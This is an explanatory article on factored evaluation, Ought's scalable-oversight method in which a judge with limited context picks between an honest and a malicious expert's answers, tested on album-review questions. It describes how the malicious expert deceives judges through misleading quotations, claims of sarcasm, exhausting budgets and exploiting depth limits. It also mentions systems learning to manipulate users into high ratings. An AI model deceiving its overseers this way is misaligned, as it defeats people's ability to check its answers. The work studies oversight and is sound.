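# Factored evaluation: how a judge with limited context can pick the honest answer between two experts

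## Before 2019: how a person might check an expert who knows more

Factored evaluation is a method for deciding which of two answers to a question is better when the judge cannot read or understand all the evidence. The judge asks the experts who gave the answers smaller questions. Other people settle those questions in the same way, until the questions are easy enough to settle directly. Ought, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, developed the method and tested it with human participants in 2019 and 2020. Ought wanted a way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people who train them, and it drew on two 2018 proposals, debate and iterated amplification.

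### The supervision problem

Ought's June 2019 talk, *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, uses the running example of a person who wears glasses and wonders whether to have laser eye surgery. A good answer depends on medical facts, such as the risk of the procedure, and on what the person cares about. One expert advises against surgery because the risk of complications outweighs the possible benefits. Another recommends it because over ten years it will pay for itself in avoided costs and saved time. Both answers sound reasonable. Ought also assumes that the experts care only about the score their answers receive, which for a human expert might mean a fee.

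It is hard for the person to tell which expert deserves the fee. Waiting for the outcome may take years, and even then the result can be difficult to interpret, since a patient who is content after ten years might have been just as content with glasses. Checking the experts' reasoning does not work well either, because the person asked them for knowledge that he or she lacks. Ought calls such tasks open-ended. Anyone can check whether Bob paid for a book, but judging whether it will help him is harder, and much of the work is figuring out what "help" means for him.

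The same difficulty limits what people can train machines to do. In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to earn higher rewards, so someone or something has to supply that number. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sort tasks by where the training signal can come from. For Go, a program can compute it from the rules. For labelling images or driving, a person can demonstrate the task or judge the attempt. They call tasks such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network "beyond human scale" because no single person can do them, or take in enough of what is going on to judge a system that does.

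Developers who face such a task often settle for a measurable proxy that usually goes along with what they want. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user-reported satisfaction, which may track long-term benefit quite well until a system optimises it hard. The system may then learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. The laser surgery case has the same problem if both answers come from a language model and the person's choice is the reward. If plausible wrong answers regularly win, training will teach the model to produce them. The problem persisted as language models improved. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) restates it for pre-trained systems, whose tasks can become too complicated for people to judge directly.

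### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) ask what help a judge would need. A person can show a robot how to pick up a block, and can recognise a good backflip by an oddly shaped robot even without being able to demonstrate one. On harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, so a second system that points out flaws would help. But the alleged flaw may itself be a mistake that someone then has to point out, and continuing this exchange leads to debate.

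In a debate, two AI systems receive the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit, then a human judge reads the whole exchange and declares a winner. Because one side's gain is the other's loss, each has a reason to expose the other's errors. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to pick the side that said the most useful true thing. The debates are needed only for training, and afterwards a user can take the system's opening answer.

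In their example, two systems, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Bob's first statement might have felt sure about Bali, having forgotten about passports, and one who stopped a statement later might have felt sure about Alaska. The debate therefore continues even if the judge feels certain, and ends when one side resigns because it no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind.

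Nobody in this exchange mentions Bali's beaches or Alaska's summer weather. The complete case for and against each destination is a tree of every possible argument, every reply to it, every reply to that reply, and so on. If each side had ten possible statements at every turn, four turns would allow 10,000 different debates, and the judge reads only one. Irving and colleagues argue that one debate can still be good evidence about the whole tree if both debaters are strong, because a debater who had a better reply would have used it. They compare this with Go. The best opening move depends on an enormous number of possible continuations, but a novice can count the score at the end of one game between two strong players, and the result is some evidence of which player chose better moves.

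The saving requires some rather unnatural rules. A debater who drops one line of argument for another loses, even if the new argument is good. If Alice had answered Bob's proposal of Bali by switching to Hawaii, Bob should have won. A debater also wins by refuting just one of an opponent's points, however many the opponent made. Human judges may find this hard to accept, particularly if the moving points were the ones left unrefuted.

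When a question is about a document too long for the judge to read, the debaters may show the judge small parts of it. This works only if neither side can falsify what it shows, a condition Ought later built into its experiments.

All of this depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that in such a game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They support the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, in which an algorithm replaces the human judge, but they treat whether it holds in any real setting as an empirical question. They also give reasons to doubt it. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and one path through the tree may rely on premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not. Arguments built from many weak pieces of evidence are also a problem, because refuting one piece proves little. For these, they suggest making debaters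 state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if it was overstated.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano and colleagues pursue the same goal with a more cooperative method, in which a person, *H*, works with a system in training, *X*. When *H* receives a hard question *Q*, *H* may ask a copy of *X* an easier question *Q₁* and read its answer *A₁*, then ask *Q₂*, and so on for a fixed number of rounds. *H* then uses these partial answers to write an answer *A* to the original question. They write Amplify<sup>*H*</sup>(*X*) for the combination of *H* and several copies of *X*, and they train *X* to predict, from the question alone, what the combination would answer.

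At the start *X* answers at random and is no help, so *H* manages only the questions that a person can answer unaided. *X* learns to copy those answers. From then on *H* can leave the simple pieces to *X* and answer slightly harder questions, which *X* learns in turn. In idealised form, each new version of the system imitates the amplified version of its predecessor:

*X*ₙ₊₁ ≈ Amplify<sup>*H*</sup>(*X*ₙ)

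If everything goes well, the final system behaves roughly like an exponentially large team of copies of *H*, without anyone having to assemble that team. *H* also never needs to see everything relevant to the question. For example, to identify the largest risks in a hundred-page design document, *H* can look at small parts of it and delegate questions about the rest.

In one of the paper's test problems, the system receives a permutation σ of the numbers from 1 to 64, which is a rule that sends each number to a number in the same range, with no two sent to the same place. It has to say where a given number *x* ends up after *k* applications of the rule. The system can split a question about eight applications into two questions about four, first finding *y* = σ⁴(*x*) and then σ⁴(*y*), which equals σ⁸(*x*). Whoever combines the answers needs to know that this split is valid, but does not need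 to know the permutation.

On five toy problems of this sort, Christiano and colleagues found that a system trained by amplification learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed only tens of thousands of decompositions from outside, whereas ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers. However, a hand-written algorithm played the part of *H*, and a good way of splitting the question was already available for each problem. The researchers state that the experiments give no information about whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks.

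Amplification and debate both let a limited person draw on answers to smaller questions. In amplification, an independent copy of *X* answers each one, while in debate the answers come from debaters trained to defend a particular answer to the main question. Factored evaluation later borrowed from both, using experts with opposing aims and a recursive procedure for settling each smaller question.

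### Factored cognition and Ought's experiments of 2018

Ought's main research topic was whether people can break up difficult thinking in this way. It called the approach factored cognition, which means doing complex thinking through many workers who each see only a small part of it. *Factored Cognition*, Ought's overview of the project, introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person has fifteen minutes and a computer to answer a question. That is enough for many questions, but probably not for one about spontaneously broken supersymmetry if the person has never studied the relevant physics. Now the person gets a hundred assistants, each a fast copy of that person with fifteen minutes of their own, and each assistant may get a hundred assistants in turn.

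Three levels down there are a million assistants, and at fifteen minutes each they do 250,000 hours of work. That is far too much for an everyday question, so iterated amplification trains a system to imitate the result instead.

The factored cognition hypothesis is that enough workers, each with little context, can together do what one worker with full context can do. A more ambitious version is that they can do much more. Neither is obviously true. A student who solves a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook has usually spent weeks on the earlier chapters and picked up habits and concepts that are hard to put into words. A crowd of newcomers with fifteen minutes each would have to write all of that down and pass it on.

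A chain of small questions can carry out any algorithm, as Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, showed in late 2018. He used a question-answering prototype to build an evaluator for the lambda calculus, a minimal language that can express any computation. After people had worked through two small examples, the prototype could evaluate every later expression without help. A separate and much harder problem is whether people who see only fragments can come up with the right algorithm for a question about, say, surgery.

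By July 2018, Ought had published a survey of ways to divide up cognitive work and built two software prototypes, but its tests had been informal, with one user at a time (Ought, 2018). It ran group experiments in the second half of the year, which its end-of-year update described as exploratory and meant mainly for learning how to run such experiments (Ought, 2018).

Participants spent about 100 hours on them, split evenly between two web applications. One of these, Mosaic, shows each participant one question in isolation and lets them answer it or split it further. Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten people each, drawn from the AI company OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In six of the sessions, they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. They generally had 90 seconds for each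 piece of work. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one or two hours, so most questions were unfinished when the session ended. Ought thought the groups would have solved many or all of them with more time. It also concluded that the 90-second limit had made people frantic, and that it would be better to limit how much text each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters.

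The other application, Relay, did not prescribe any way of splitting the work. A participant spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming puzzle, left notes, and handed over to the next person. Ninety-eight people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles, of which they solved four. It is hard to tell how much this low success rate reflects on factored cognition. Some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone even with unlimited time, and some inherited errors from strangers whose work they could not quickly check. Ought did not report how the same people did without the ten-minute limit, so we can't tell how many failures came from dividing the work and how many from the difficulty of the puzzles. Ought concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and doubted that the experiments had reached the hard part yet.

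### From producing answers to judging them

In all these experiments, people broke a task down to complete it, which Ought calls factored generation. Factored evaluation uses the same kind of breakdown to decide which of the given answers is better. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives the example of a participant who has to list all the nouns in a sentence. For factored evaluation, the task becomes saying whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer to a question about those nouns. Judging an answer is often easier than producing one. For example, checking a finished Sudoku takes far less effort than solving it.

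In the laser surgery example, the root question, which the whole process exists to settle, is "Should I get laser eye surgery or wear glasses?" The judge is the person who must choose between the two answers without seeing all the evidence, and a model could also take that role. The experts see all the evidence. In the game that Ought ran in 2019, one expert was honest and argued for the right answer, and the other was malicious and tried to get a wrong one chosen.

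The judge cannot decide the root question directly, so they ask a sub-question, which both experts answer and a separate judge decides. Ought's example is which factors a person should consider when making this decision. One answer begins with appearance and effectiveness, the other with fraud and mutations. A judge who knows nothing about eye surgery may not be able to choose between these lists either, but can ask a further sub-question about which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts mention. If one expert answers "appearance, cost, risk of complications" and the other "fraud, cancer risk", a judge can read the ten posts and pick the answer that matches them. A question that a judge decides directly is a base case. The judge who asked it receives the verdict and can combine it with others, such as a verdict on what the latest clinical trial mentions, to choose between the two lists.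 The judge of the root question can then rely on the chosen list and ask how surgery and glasses compare on those factors.

Depth is the number of levels below the root. A judge who decides the root question directly works at depth 0, and the chain from the surgery decision through the list of factors to the Reddit posts has depth 2. In the written arguments that Ought (2020) tested later, supporting quotations count as a level, so a claim backed directly by quotations has depth 1.

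Ought describes factored evaluation as effectively iterated amplification with reinforcement learning as the training step. The judge, helped by the verdicts on sub-questions, takes the role of the amplified person, and the judge's choice becomes a reward for the system instead of an answer to imitate. The system that earns the reward may try to mislead the judge at every level, including in its answers to sub-questions. The Reddit posts are useful because a judge can read them without relying on either expert.

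## Spring 2019: the question game with one honest and one malicious expert

### Why Ought changed its experiments

In March 2019, Ought switched from factored generation to factored evaluation. In an online comment, Andreas Stuhlmüller, its founder and president, called this the biggest recent change to a set-up that had been changing a lot from week to week. Ought was still running small experiments with people who knew the research, because it wanted feedback on the design before it collected much data. Stuhlmüller thought scaling up any earlier version would have been a mistake.

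In the noun example, the participant now had to choose between "dog" and "cat" instead of listing every noun. If the sentence is too long for one person to read, listing its nouns requires sending every part to somebody and merging what comes back, but finding out whether "cat" occurs at all may be enough to make the choice. The result is less useful than a full list because factored evaluation can only pick the better of the answers on offer. If the sentence contains nine nouns, including "dog" but not "cat", then "dog" is a poor answer but still the better of the two.

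Ought gave four reasons for the change. One was that experts who can already answer a question well should just answer it. The 2018 groups had spent far longer on reading-comprehension questions than one person needs, and at best they reached the answer that person would have given. Ought especially wanted to use machine-learning systems trained end to end, which learn to go from question to answer without anyone specifying the steps in between. Developers could leave such a system unchanged, provided someone can evaluate its answers.

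Checking an answer is also often easier than producing it, as with a Sudoku. Ought claims this for many tasks, but not all. It plausibly applies to questions about a music review, because writing a fair summary requires reading the whole review, while a single sentence from it may be enough to show that a summary is wrong.

Ought had also found, after a few experiments, that factored generation needs extremely large trees of questions for any interesting task. If every question leads to six smaller ones, a tree with four levels below the root contains 1,554 sub-questions. Ought considered a shortcut in which an expert, which it called an oracle, would answer a whole branch at once, so that participants would work through only the hardest branches. An adversary could choose those branches, and would win by finding one where the breakdown fails. This design was already close to factored evaluation.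 Switching to factored evaluation did not make the trees small, however, and their size soon caused problems in the new experiments too.

The last reason was about training. Factored generation produces a demonstration of one good answer. That is enough if a system can copy it exactly, but otherwise the trainers need to know how much worse the system's answer is. Suppose the demonstration is "The reviewer likes the album but finds it too long." One system writes "The reviewer likes the album but finds it too loud", and another writes "A good record that needed fewer songs". Counting the words each answer shares with the demonstration would reward the first system, though its answer is wrong and the second system's is right. Trainers would need some other measure of distance, which factored generation does not supply. Factored evaluation avoids the problem because the judge ranks two answers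 by choosing between them, and trainers can use that choice as a reward.

The change also moved Ought from the imitation version of iterated amplification to the reinforcement version. Stuhlmüller looked back on an earlier presentation of factored cognition and wrote that he would now describe the reinforcement version. Imitation is easier to explain, but he thought a competitive system would probably need reinforcement learning eventually.

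Ought did not give up on factored generation for good. It expected that deployed systems would probably use both factored generation and factored evaluation, or another mechanism that combined their advantages.

### The rules

Ought ultimately wanted to test the method on questions like the one about laser eye surgery, but those were too difficult to start with. It looked for a simpler task in which the experts would still know more than the judge, since that was the most important feature. It created this difference artificially by having the experts read an article that the judge had not read, so anyone could serve as an expert. Questions about an article also have right and wrong answers, so the experimenters could tell afterwards whether the judge chose well.

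Ought described the game as follows, leaving out a few details:

1. The hidden text is an album review from Pitchfork, an online music magazine. The root question is what the author of the review thinks of the album.
2. A judge has to choose between two answers to this question. The judge may read at most 650 characters, or roughly a hundred words, and so can never read the whole review.
3. Two experts can read the whole review, and each of them provides one of the answers. One expert is honest and the other is malicious, and the judge does not know which is which.
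4. The judge may ask up to six questions before choosing.
5. The experts can quote from the review. Nobody can falsify a quotation or its position in the text.
6. Every question that the judge asks starts a new round of the same game. Both experts answer it, and a new judge decides which of these two new answers is the honest one. That judge can ask sub-questions as well.

For the game to end, some judge on every branch has to choose an answer without asking anything.

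The sixth rule makes this game quite different from the debate Irving and colleagues proposed, in which one judge follows the entire exchange. In Ought's game, another judge settles any dispute over a sub-question, and the root judge sees only the result. This keeps each person's reading short, but it takes many people. If every judge uses all six questions, one level of sub-questions requires seven judges including the root judge, two levels require 43, and three require 259. Some of Ought's trees never finished, and Ought had to change the game later that year.

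### What the players see and want

The judge of the root question sees the question, the two answers and the results of any sub-questions. In its June talk, Ought explained that a sub-question goes to a new judge, who sees only that sub-question and the experts' answers to it. This judge does not know the root question or which side the verdict will help. Every judge aims to pick the honest answer to the question they are given.

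The two experts have the same information and opposite aims. Stuhlmüller explained after his talk that Ought simply told the honest expert to read the article and be as accurate and honest as possible. It told the malicious expert to trick the judge into choosing a wrong answer, and rewarded this expert for succeeding. The wrong answer had to sound plausible to the judge but be clearly wrong to anyone who had read the whole article. Without the second condition, the malicious expert could win with a debatable reading of the text, and nobody could say whether the judge had made a mistake.

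Ought was not yet rewarding the honest expert. Stuhlmüller said that doing so would be the right design in the long run, but that for now Ought relied on participants to do the right thing. The experiments could therefore test whether judges recognise an honest answer when somebody offers one, but not whether experts who care only about their score would choose to be honest. The machine-learning version has no assigned roles, because Ought imagines both answers as samples from the same language model.

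Ought believed that, to show the method works, judges would have to choose the honest answer consistently, even against a malicious expert who is very strong or has many advantages. Future systems might be much better than people at finding plausible wrong answers, and the game would have to work with them too.

### An invented example

Here is an invented example, with a review short enough to print in full:

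> Mara Voss spent six years on *Salt Hours*, her third album, and its best songs start twenty minutes in. The opening songs are pretty and tasteful, but on first listen I found them bland and forgettable. A friend who heard them in my kitchen asked whether the radio was on. The album gets much better with "Ferry", an eleven-minute song about her father's death. Voss drops the strings, lets her voice crack, and sings with a plainness she has avoided until now. The four songs after it are just as good. When I replayed the opening after finishing the album, she sounded like someone trying to keep her composure. I have played the whole album every night since.

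This is about 700 characters, slightly more than a judge may read. The root question is what the reviewer thinks of the album. The honest expert answers that the reviewer loves all of it, although the opening songs took a second listen to appreciate. The malicious expert answers that the reviewer loves the second half but thinks the opening songs let the album down.

Ana, the judge of the root question, could believe either answer. She notices that the experts agree about the second half and differ only about the opening songs, so she asks, "What is the reviewer's final opinion of the opening songs?"

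Her question goes to a new judge, Ben, with a new pair of answers. The honest expert says that the reviewer came to like the songs. The malicious expert says that the reviewer finds them dull, and quotes the third sentence of the review, which calls them "pretty, tasteful and impossible to remember". The quotation is genuine, and if Ben had to choose now, he might well pick this answer. But the quotation comes early in the review, and Ana asked about the reviewer's final opinion. Ben asks, "What is the last thing the reviewer writes about how the opening songs sound?"

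This question goes to Chloe. The malicious expert answers with the fourth sentence, in which a friend asks whether the radio is on. The honest expert answers with the eighth, in which the reviewer plays the opening again and "what had sounded bland now sounded like someone trying to keep her composure". Chloe has never heard of the album and does not know what Ana is trying to decide. She can see that both quotations are about the opening songs and that the eighth sentence comes after the fourth. She chooses the honest expert's answer without asking any questions of her own, so the question she was given is a base case.

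Ben receives the answer that Chloe chose. He can now see that the malicious expert quoted an opinion the reviewer later took back, so he chooses the answer that the reviewer came to like the songs. Ana receives this answer, which contradicts the malicious expert's answer to the root question, so she chooses the honest one. The tree has depth 2, and the three judges together have seen parts of three of the nine sentences.

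Ana was lucky that the two answers differed in only one respect, which gave her an obvious question to ask. In the June talk, Ought demonstrated the game with questions that a judge could use in almost any dispute. The experts had read the Wikipedia article on Project Habakkuk, a British plan from the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of pykrete, a mixture of wood pulp and ice. According to one answer, the plan could not have worked because the approach had fundamental problems. According to the other, it could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it.

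In Stuhlmüller's walk-through, the judge asks for the best argument that one answer is better than the other. The reply is that *MythBusters*, a science television programme, showed that a boat can be built from pykrete. The judge then asks how strong this argument is. A new judge has to choose between the answer that it is strong and the answer that certain claims refute it. One such claim is that the programme's makers did not think the method would work at scale. The new judge asks whether such a claim would refute the argument if it were true, and whether it is true. A further judge sees two answers with different quotations from the article. One quotation is about pykrete being bulletproof, and the other reports that the programme's makers built a small boat but doubted that anyone could build an aircraft carrier this way. Only the second quotation bears on the question, and the judge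 can see this without knowing anything about pykrete.

The verdict removes one argument that the plan could have worked. It does not prove that the plan was hopeless, since there might be better arguments, which the root judge would also have to ask about. Asking for the *best* argument reduces this problem, because if the malicious expert's best argument fails, the judge has some reason to doubt the others. But the judge is relying on the malicious expert to have used the best argument available.

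### Why the honest answer should win

Stuhlmüller describes the process as building up incentives step by step. If judges can reward good answers to small questions, they can use those answers to reward good answers to slightly larger questions, and so on up to the root. One can state this as a proof by induction with three premises:

1. Judges decide base cases correctly.
2. A judge who has correct answers to the sub-questions combines them correctly, and so chooses the right answer to the question above.
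3. The honest expert can find the right answer to every sub-question and defend it.

The proof starts at the bottom of the tree. A question with no levels below it is a base case, and its judge chooses correctly by premise 1. Now suppose that judges choose correctly on every question with fewer than *d* levels below it, and consider a question with *d* levels below it. Each of its sub-questions has at most *d* − 1 levels below it. By premise 3, the honest expert gives the right answer to each sub-question, so the right answer is one of the two that the sub-question's judge sees. By the supposition, that judge chooses it. The judge of the original question therefore receives only correct answers to the sub-questions, and by premise 2 chooses correctly too. Repeating this step one level at a time extends the result to the root.

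If the premises hold, the malicious expert cannot win by lying about a sub-question, because the judge of that sub-question will reject the lie. An expert who cares only about the score would then do best to give the right answer from the start. This matters for training, where nobody can simply tell an expert to be honest.

The proof starts from the base cases, so it works for a tree of any finite depth. It doesn't apply if the judges on one branch keep asking new questions and never reach a base case.

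#### Premise 1: base cases and quotations

The fifth rule, on quotations, supports premise 1. Almost everything a judge reads comes from the experts, and one of them is trying to deceive. Without the rule, Chloe could not have told whether the malicious expert had made up one of the two sentences that supposedly came from the review. Asking judges at further levels would only have produced more claims, which they could not have checked either. A genuine quotation gives judges evidence that neither expert can change. Ought calls the quotations "the ground truth anchoring this game".

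The experts must also be unable to lie about where a quotation appears in the review, particularly when the reviewer's opinion changes. If the malicious expert could have claimed that the remark about the radio came at the end, Chloe would have chosen the wrong answer, even though the quotation was genuine. Positions also help a judge check whether two quoted sentences are adjacent or an expert has left something out between them.

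Quotations are less useful for showing that the text does not contain something. Suppose the malicious expert falsely claims that the reviewer criticises the drumming in *Salt Hours*. The honest expert cannot prove with a quotation that the review contains no such criticism. But the judge can ask the malicious expert to quote it. Since no such sentence exists, the malicious expert can only quote a different one and argue that it is about the drumming.

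A genuine quotation can also mislead. In its 2020 experiment with claim trees, Ought found that a short passage could look like strong evidence for a false claim, while the context that corrected this impression was scattered through the review. Irony makes the problem worse. The malicious expert in the invented example could have accepted the eighth sentence and claimed that the reviewer meant it sarcastically. Reviewers rarely say whether they are joking, so Chloe could no longer have settled the matter by looking at two quotations.

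The rule also requires a text that both sides accept. Ought planned to move from articles to whole books, then to experts with access to everything Google can find, and eventually to experts in fields such as physics, whose knowledge a judge could not learn in a reasonable time. A physicist's understanding of a problem is not all written down in a document the judge can consult. For some questions the base case might be a published measurement, but for others it is not obvious what would replace the quotation.

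#### Premise 2: asking and combining

Two rules help with premise 2. The judge can ask up to six questions, so they don't have to rely on a single misleading answer. Each question goes to a new judge, so the judge above has to read only the result. But the judge above then has to interpret the answer without having seen the evidence for it. Ben had to realise that the later remark about the opening songs outweighed the earlier one. If he had counted them as one point for each side, Chloe's correct information would not have been enough for him to pick the honest answer.

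Premise 2 also depends on asking the right questions. If Ana had asked what the reviewer thinks of "Ferry", she would have received a correct answer that did not help her, because both experts agreed about that song. So the premise can be true only of judges who use no more than six questions to get answers that settle the question above.

In a comment on Abram Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah distinguishes two versions of the factored cognition hypothesis. In the strong version, a person can answer any question either directly or by finding suitable sub-questions and combining their answers. In the weak version, a suitable tree of sub-questions exists and the person can check each step, but someone else may have to find the tree. Shah argues that iterated amplification relies on the strong version, because a person has to split the question.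 Debate needs only the weak version, but the debaters must be capable enough to find the tree.

Ought's game can match either version. The rules let the judge choose the questions, which suggests the strong version, and Ana had to work out that the opening songs were the point in dispute. But the judge in the Habakkuk example asked for the best argument and then how strong it was, which takes no insight into the subject. The experts supplied the substance, and the judges mostly had to check it. General questions like these make the judge's job easier and the honest expert's harder. Ought spent much of the following months looking for reliable question strategies.

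#### Premise 3: what the honest expert has to do

Premise 3 depends on two rules of the game, that the honest expert reads the whole text and that they get to answer every sub-question. If Ben had seen only the malicious expert's answer, he would have had no better one to choose. The premise is also fairly modest for questions about a single review, because a careful reader can find the relevant sentence. If the review does not say what the reviewer thinks of the lyrics, the honest expert can answer that it does not.

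The honest expert's task is harder when it has to find a flaw in the other side's long argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) explains that when debaters break down the problem themselves, a dishonest debater can split an easy problem into parts too hard for anyone to solve, and the honest one may know there is a mistake without being able to find it.

Ought included the 650-character limit so that the experiment would be about a judge who knows less than the experts. The limit does not support any of the premises. If anything, it makes the first two harder to satisfy, since a judge who could read the entire review would make fewer mistakes.

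#### How often the premises have to hold

The proof assumes that no judge ever makes a mistake. If Chloe had made just one mistake in the invented example and chosen the sentence about the radio, Ben would have concluded that the reviewer still disliked the opening songs, and Ana would have picked the malicious expert's answer. Ben and Ana could not have noticed the error without asking further questions.

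Suppose that each judge is right 95 per cent of the time and that mistakes are independent. Three judges in a row will all be right about 86 per cent of the time. In a full tree of depth 2, where each judge above the bottom level asks six questions, all 43 judges will be right only about 11 per cent of the time. The 11 per cent figure makes the method look worse than it is, because a judge with six answers can sometimes reach the right verdict when one of them is wrong. But assuming independence is also generous, because the malicious expert will look for the answers that judges are most likely to get wrong.

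Ought soon began to consider giving the same question to several people and combining their verdicts, so that one person's avoidable mistake would not let the malicious expert win. In its report on its first months of factored evaluation, Ought said it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably, even for questions about album reviews.

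## Summer and autumn 2019: making the questioning come to an end

One of Ought's games in 2019 ran for more than two months without anyone choosing an answer to the root question. Judges asked 42 sub-questions, and 22 people worked through 195 assignments. In October, Ought described the game as an extreme example of a general problem: trees grew too large in factored evaluation, just as they had in factored generation.

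An unfinished game doesn't show whether the method works. If a judge picks the malicious expert's answer, the experimenters can go back and find the mistake, but if the game keeps going, they can't tell whether the judges were asking good questions. In June, Stuhlmüller had hoped for relatively conclusive evidence within a year or so, at least for limited sets of questions. By October, Ought still could not say that the method worked reliably, and to find out, it first had to get its games to finish.

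The tree was not very large compared with what the rules allowed. If the root judge and the six judges one level down use all their questions, they ask 42 in total. The players needed between four and five assignments per question, which is plausible if two experts must answer each question and a judge must return to it more than once.

### Leaving the decision to the judges

Under the original rules, a branch ends when a judge chooses an answer without asking a question, but no judge is required to do this. An unsure judge has good reason to ask another question, because other people will settle it and a wrong choice could lose the game. The new answers then contain new claims that the next judge may be unsure about.

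Suppose for simplicity that every judge asks either six questions or none. In a finished tree with 43 judges, seven ask questions and 36 decide unaided. A tree of any size can finish only if more than five in every six judges decide unaided. If fewer do, new questions tend to arrive faster than people can resolve them.

Telling judges to be bolder would shorten the games, but the judges would then decide on less evidence. In the invented example about the album *Salt Hours*, Ben nearly chose the malicious expert's answer because it came with a genuine quotation. He avoided the mistake by asking one more question. He could not have known beforehand that this question would be worth asking and a further one would not.

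### Limits on questions, depth and effort

The limit of six questions per judge restricts the tree's width but not its depth. Even if every judge asks just one question, the game can go on forever. A judge could repeat the question they were given and leave the decision to somebody else. Vaniver (2019), in a discussion of iterated amplification on the Alignment Forum, treats passing a question down unchanged as an obviously incorrect strategy that training would rule out. In Ought's game, the experimenters would need a rule against it, and a judge could get around a simple rule by rewording the question.

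A limit on depth guarantees that the questioning ends, because the judges at the lowest permitted level have to choose even if their questions are too hard. With a limit of one level below the root, Ben could not have asked Chloe anything and would have had to guess. The malicious expert can also exploit the limit by giving answers that push the decisive point one level below it.

Alternatively, the lowest judge could decline to choose. Vaniver mentions "I don't know" and "Recursion depth exceeded" as answers that a worker in such a system might return. Such an answer is more honest than a guess, and Ana would at least know that nobody had settled her question. But she would still have to choose between the two answers at the root. If she picked at random, a malicious expert with a hopeless case would have raised its chance of winning from almost zero to one half by dragging out the dispute.

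One could also limit the total amount of work. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a set of design notes on combining many short pieces of human work, describes how to do this with budgets. Each person who asks a sub-question decides how much of their own budget the work on it may use, and gets back whatever is left over. Suppose Ana has a budget of ten sub-questions. She uses one to ask about the opening songs and allows Ben up to six more to answer it. He needs only one, so Ana has eight left.

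With a budget, the experimenters know the most work a question can take before they start, but Ana has to guess how hard her question is before she has seen any answers. If she had allowed nothing for further questions, Ben would again have had to decide too early. Ought mentions that Paul Christiano's implementation of a related scheme handles budgets in the same way. The notes assume that everyone is working together to produce an answer. In a game with a malicious expert, that expert can use up the budget by starting disputes about things that don't matter.

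The same notes contain a proposal for doing without a final stopping point. People start with the answer "I don't know" and keep improving it. Whenever an answer changes, the system marks the work that depends on it as out of date, and someone revises that too. In judging, the root judge would always have a provisional verdict, so two months of work would at least have produced something, but the next revision might change that verdict. A person or an algorithm also has to decide which part of the tree to improve next, because each worker sees only one part.

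### Making the questions easier

A tree must end if every question is easier than the one above it and there is a finite number of difficulty levels. Some questions have a natural measure of difficulty, such as the length of the text to be searched. To find out whether a review of 4,000 characters mentions the drumming, a judge can ask separately about each half, and the next judges can halve their parts again. After three rounds every part is 500 characters long, which is short enough for a judge to read, so the game must end there. This takes 15 judges, including the one at the root.

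Dividing the text works for finding a mention of the drumming, because the mention must be in one of the parts, but it works less well if the answer depends on how distant passages of the review fit together. In *Salt Hours*, the reviewer criticises the opening songs early on and takes the criticism back much later, so a judge who reads only the first half would get the wrong impression.

In its June talk, Ought had a looser kind of progress in mind, like moving from the decision about eye surgery to the content of ten Reddit posts. But there is no scale for checking that a sub-question is easier. In the example about the ice ship, a judge asked whether a claim was true, and an article happened to contain the answer. If the article had reported two conflicting engineering tests, the next question might have been which test was more reliable. That is much harder for someone who knows nothing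 about pykrete to answer than how strong the original argument was.

A judge might ask the experts which way of splitting a question is best, but the answer is difficult to check. Vaniver points out that we could find out how many golf balls fit into a Boeing 737, but that it is much harder to find out which style of thinking estimates such things most accurately. People who use a way of thinking to judge itself may approve it without noticing its blind spots.

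### Most Interesting Branch

Ought responded to the unfinished trees with a new version of the game, called Most Interesting Branch. In it, the honest and malicious experts agree to explore one path down the tree and yield to each other's answers on the rest.

Suppose Ana asks three questions about *Salt Hours*: what the reviewer thinks of "Ferry", what the reviewer finally thinks of the opening songs, and how often the reviewer has played the album since. The experts agree about "Ferry" and the replays but disagree about the opening songs, so only the question about the opening songs goes to another judge. If every judge asks three questions and the tree has depth 3, a full game contains 39 sub-questions, but judges have to settle only three of them on a single path.

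An expert loses nothing by yielding if a judge would have decided against it anyway, so if both experts can predict how every dispute would end, they can skip most of them without changing the result. This requires a lot of knowledge, particularly from the honest expert. Before choosing a branch, it has to know which of the malicious expert's answers are false, which of the false ones affect the answer to the question above, and which of those a judge with 650 characters will be able to recognise as false. It has to make the same choice again at the next level. An honest expert who is sure that an argument is wrong but cannot say where the mistake is might follow the wrong path and yield on the step that contains it.

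Even an honest expert who sees every lie can have trouble. The malicious expert might make a second false claim, that the reviewer now plays only the later songs. The honest expert can contest one of the two claims. If it contests the claim about the reviewer's opinion and concedes the other, Ana receives one true answer and one false one. She might well conclude that the opening songs weaken the album after all, since the reviewer supposedly skips them.

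To avoid this, Ana could treat an answer as granted only for the sake of argument when an expert yields on it, and reject the root answer of any expert who loses a single dispute. Then the honest expert needs to expose only one lie. But Ana doesn't know which expert is honest, so the rule has to apply to both. The malicious expert will attack whichever true statement judges find hardest to believe. The honest expert therefore has to know the weak points of its case and leave out true statements that are hard to defend.

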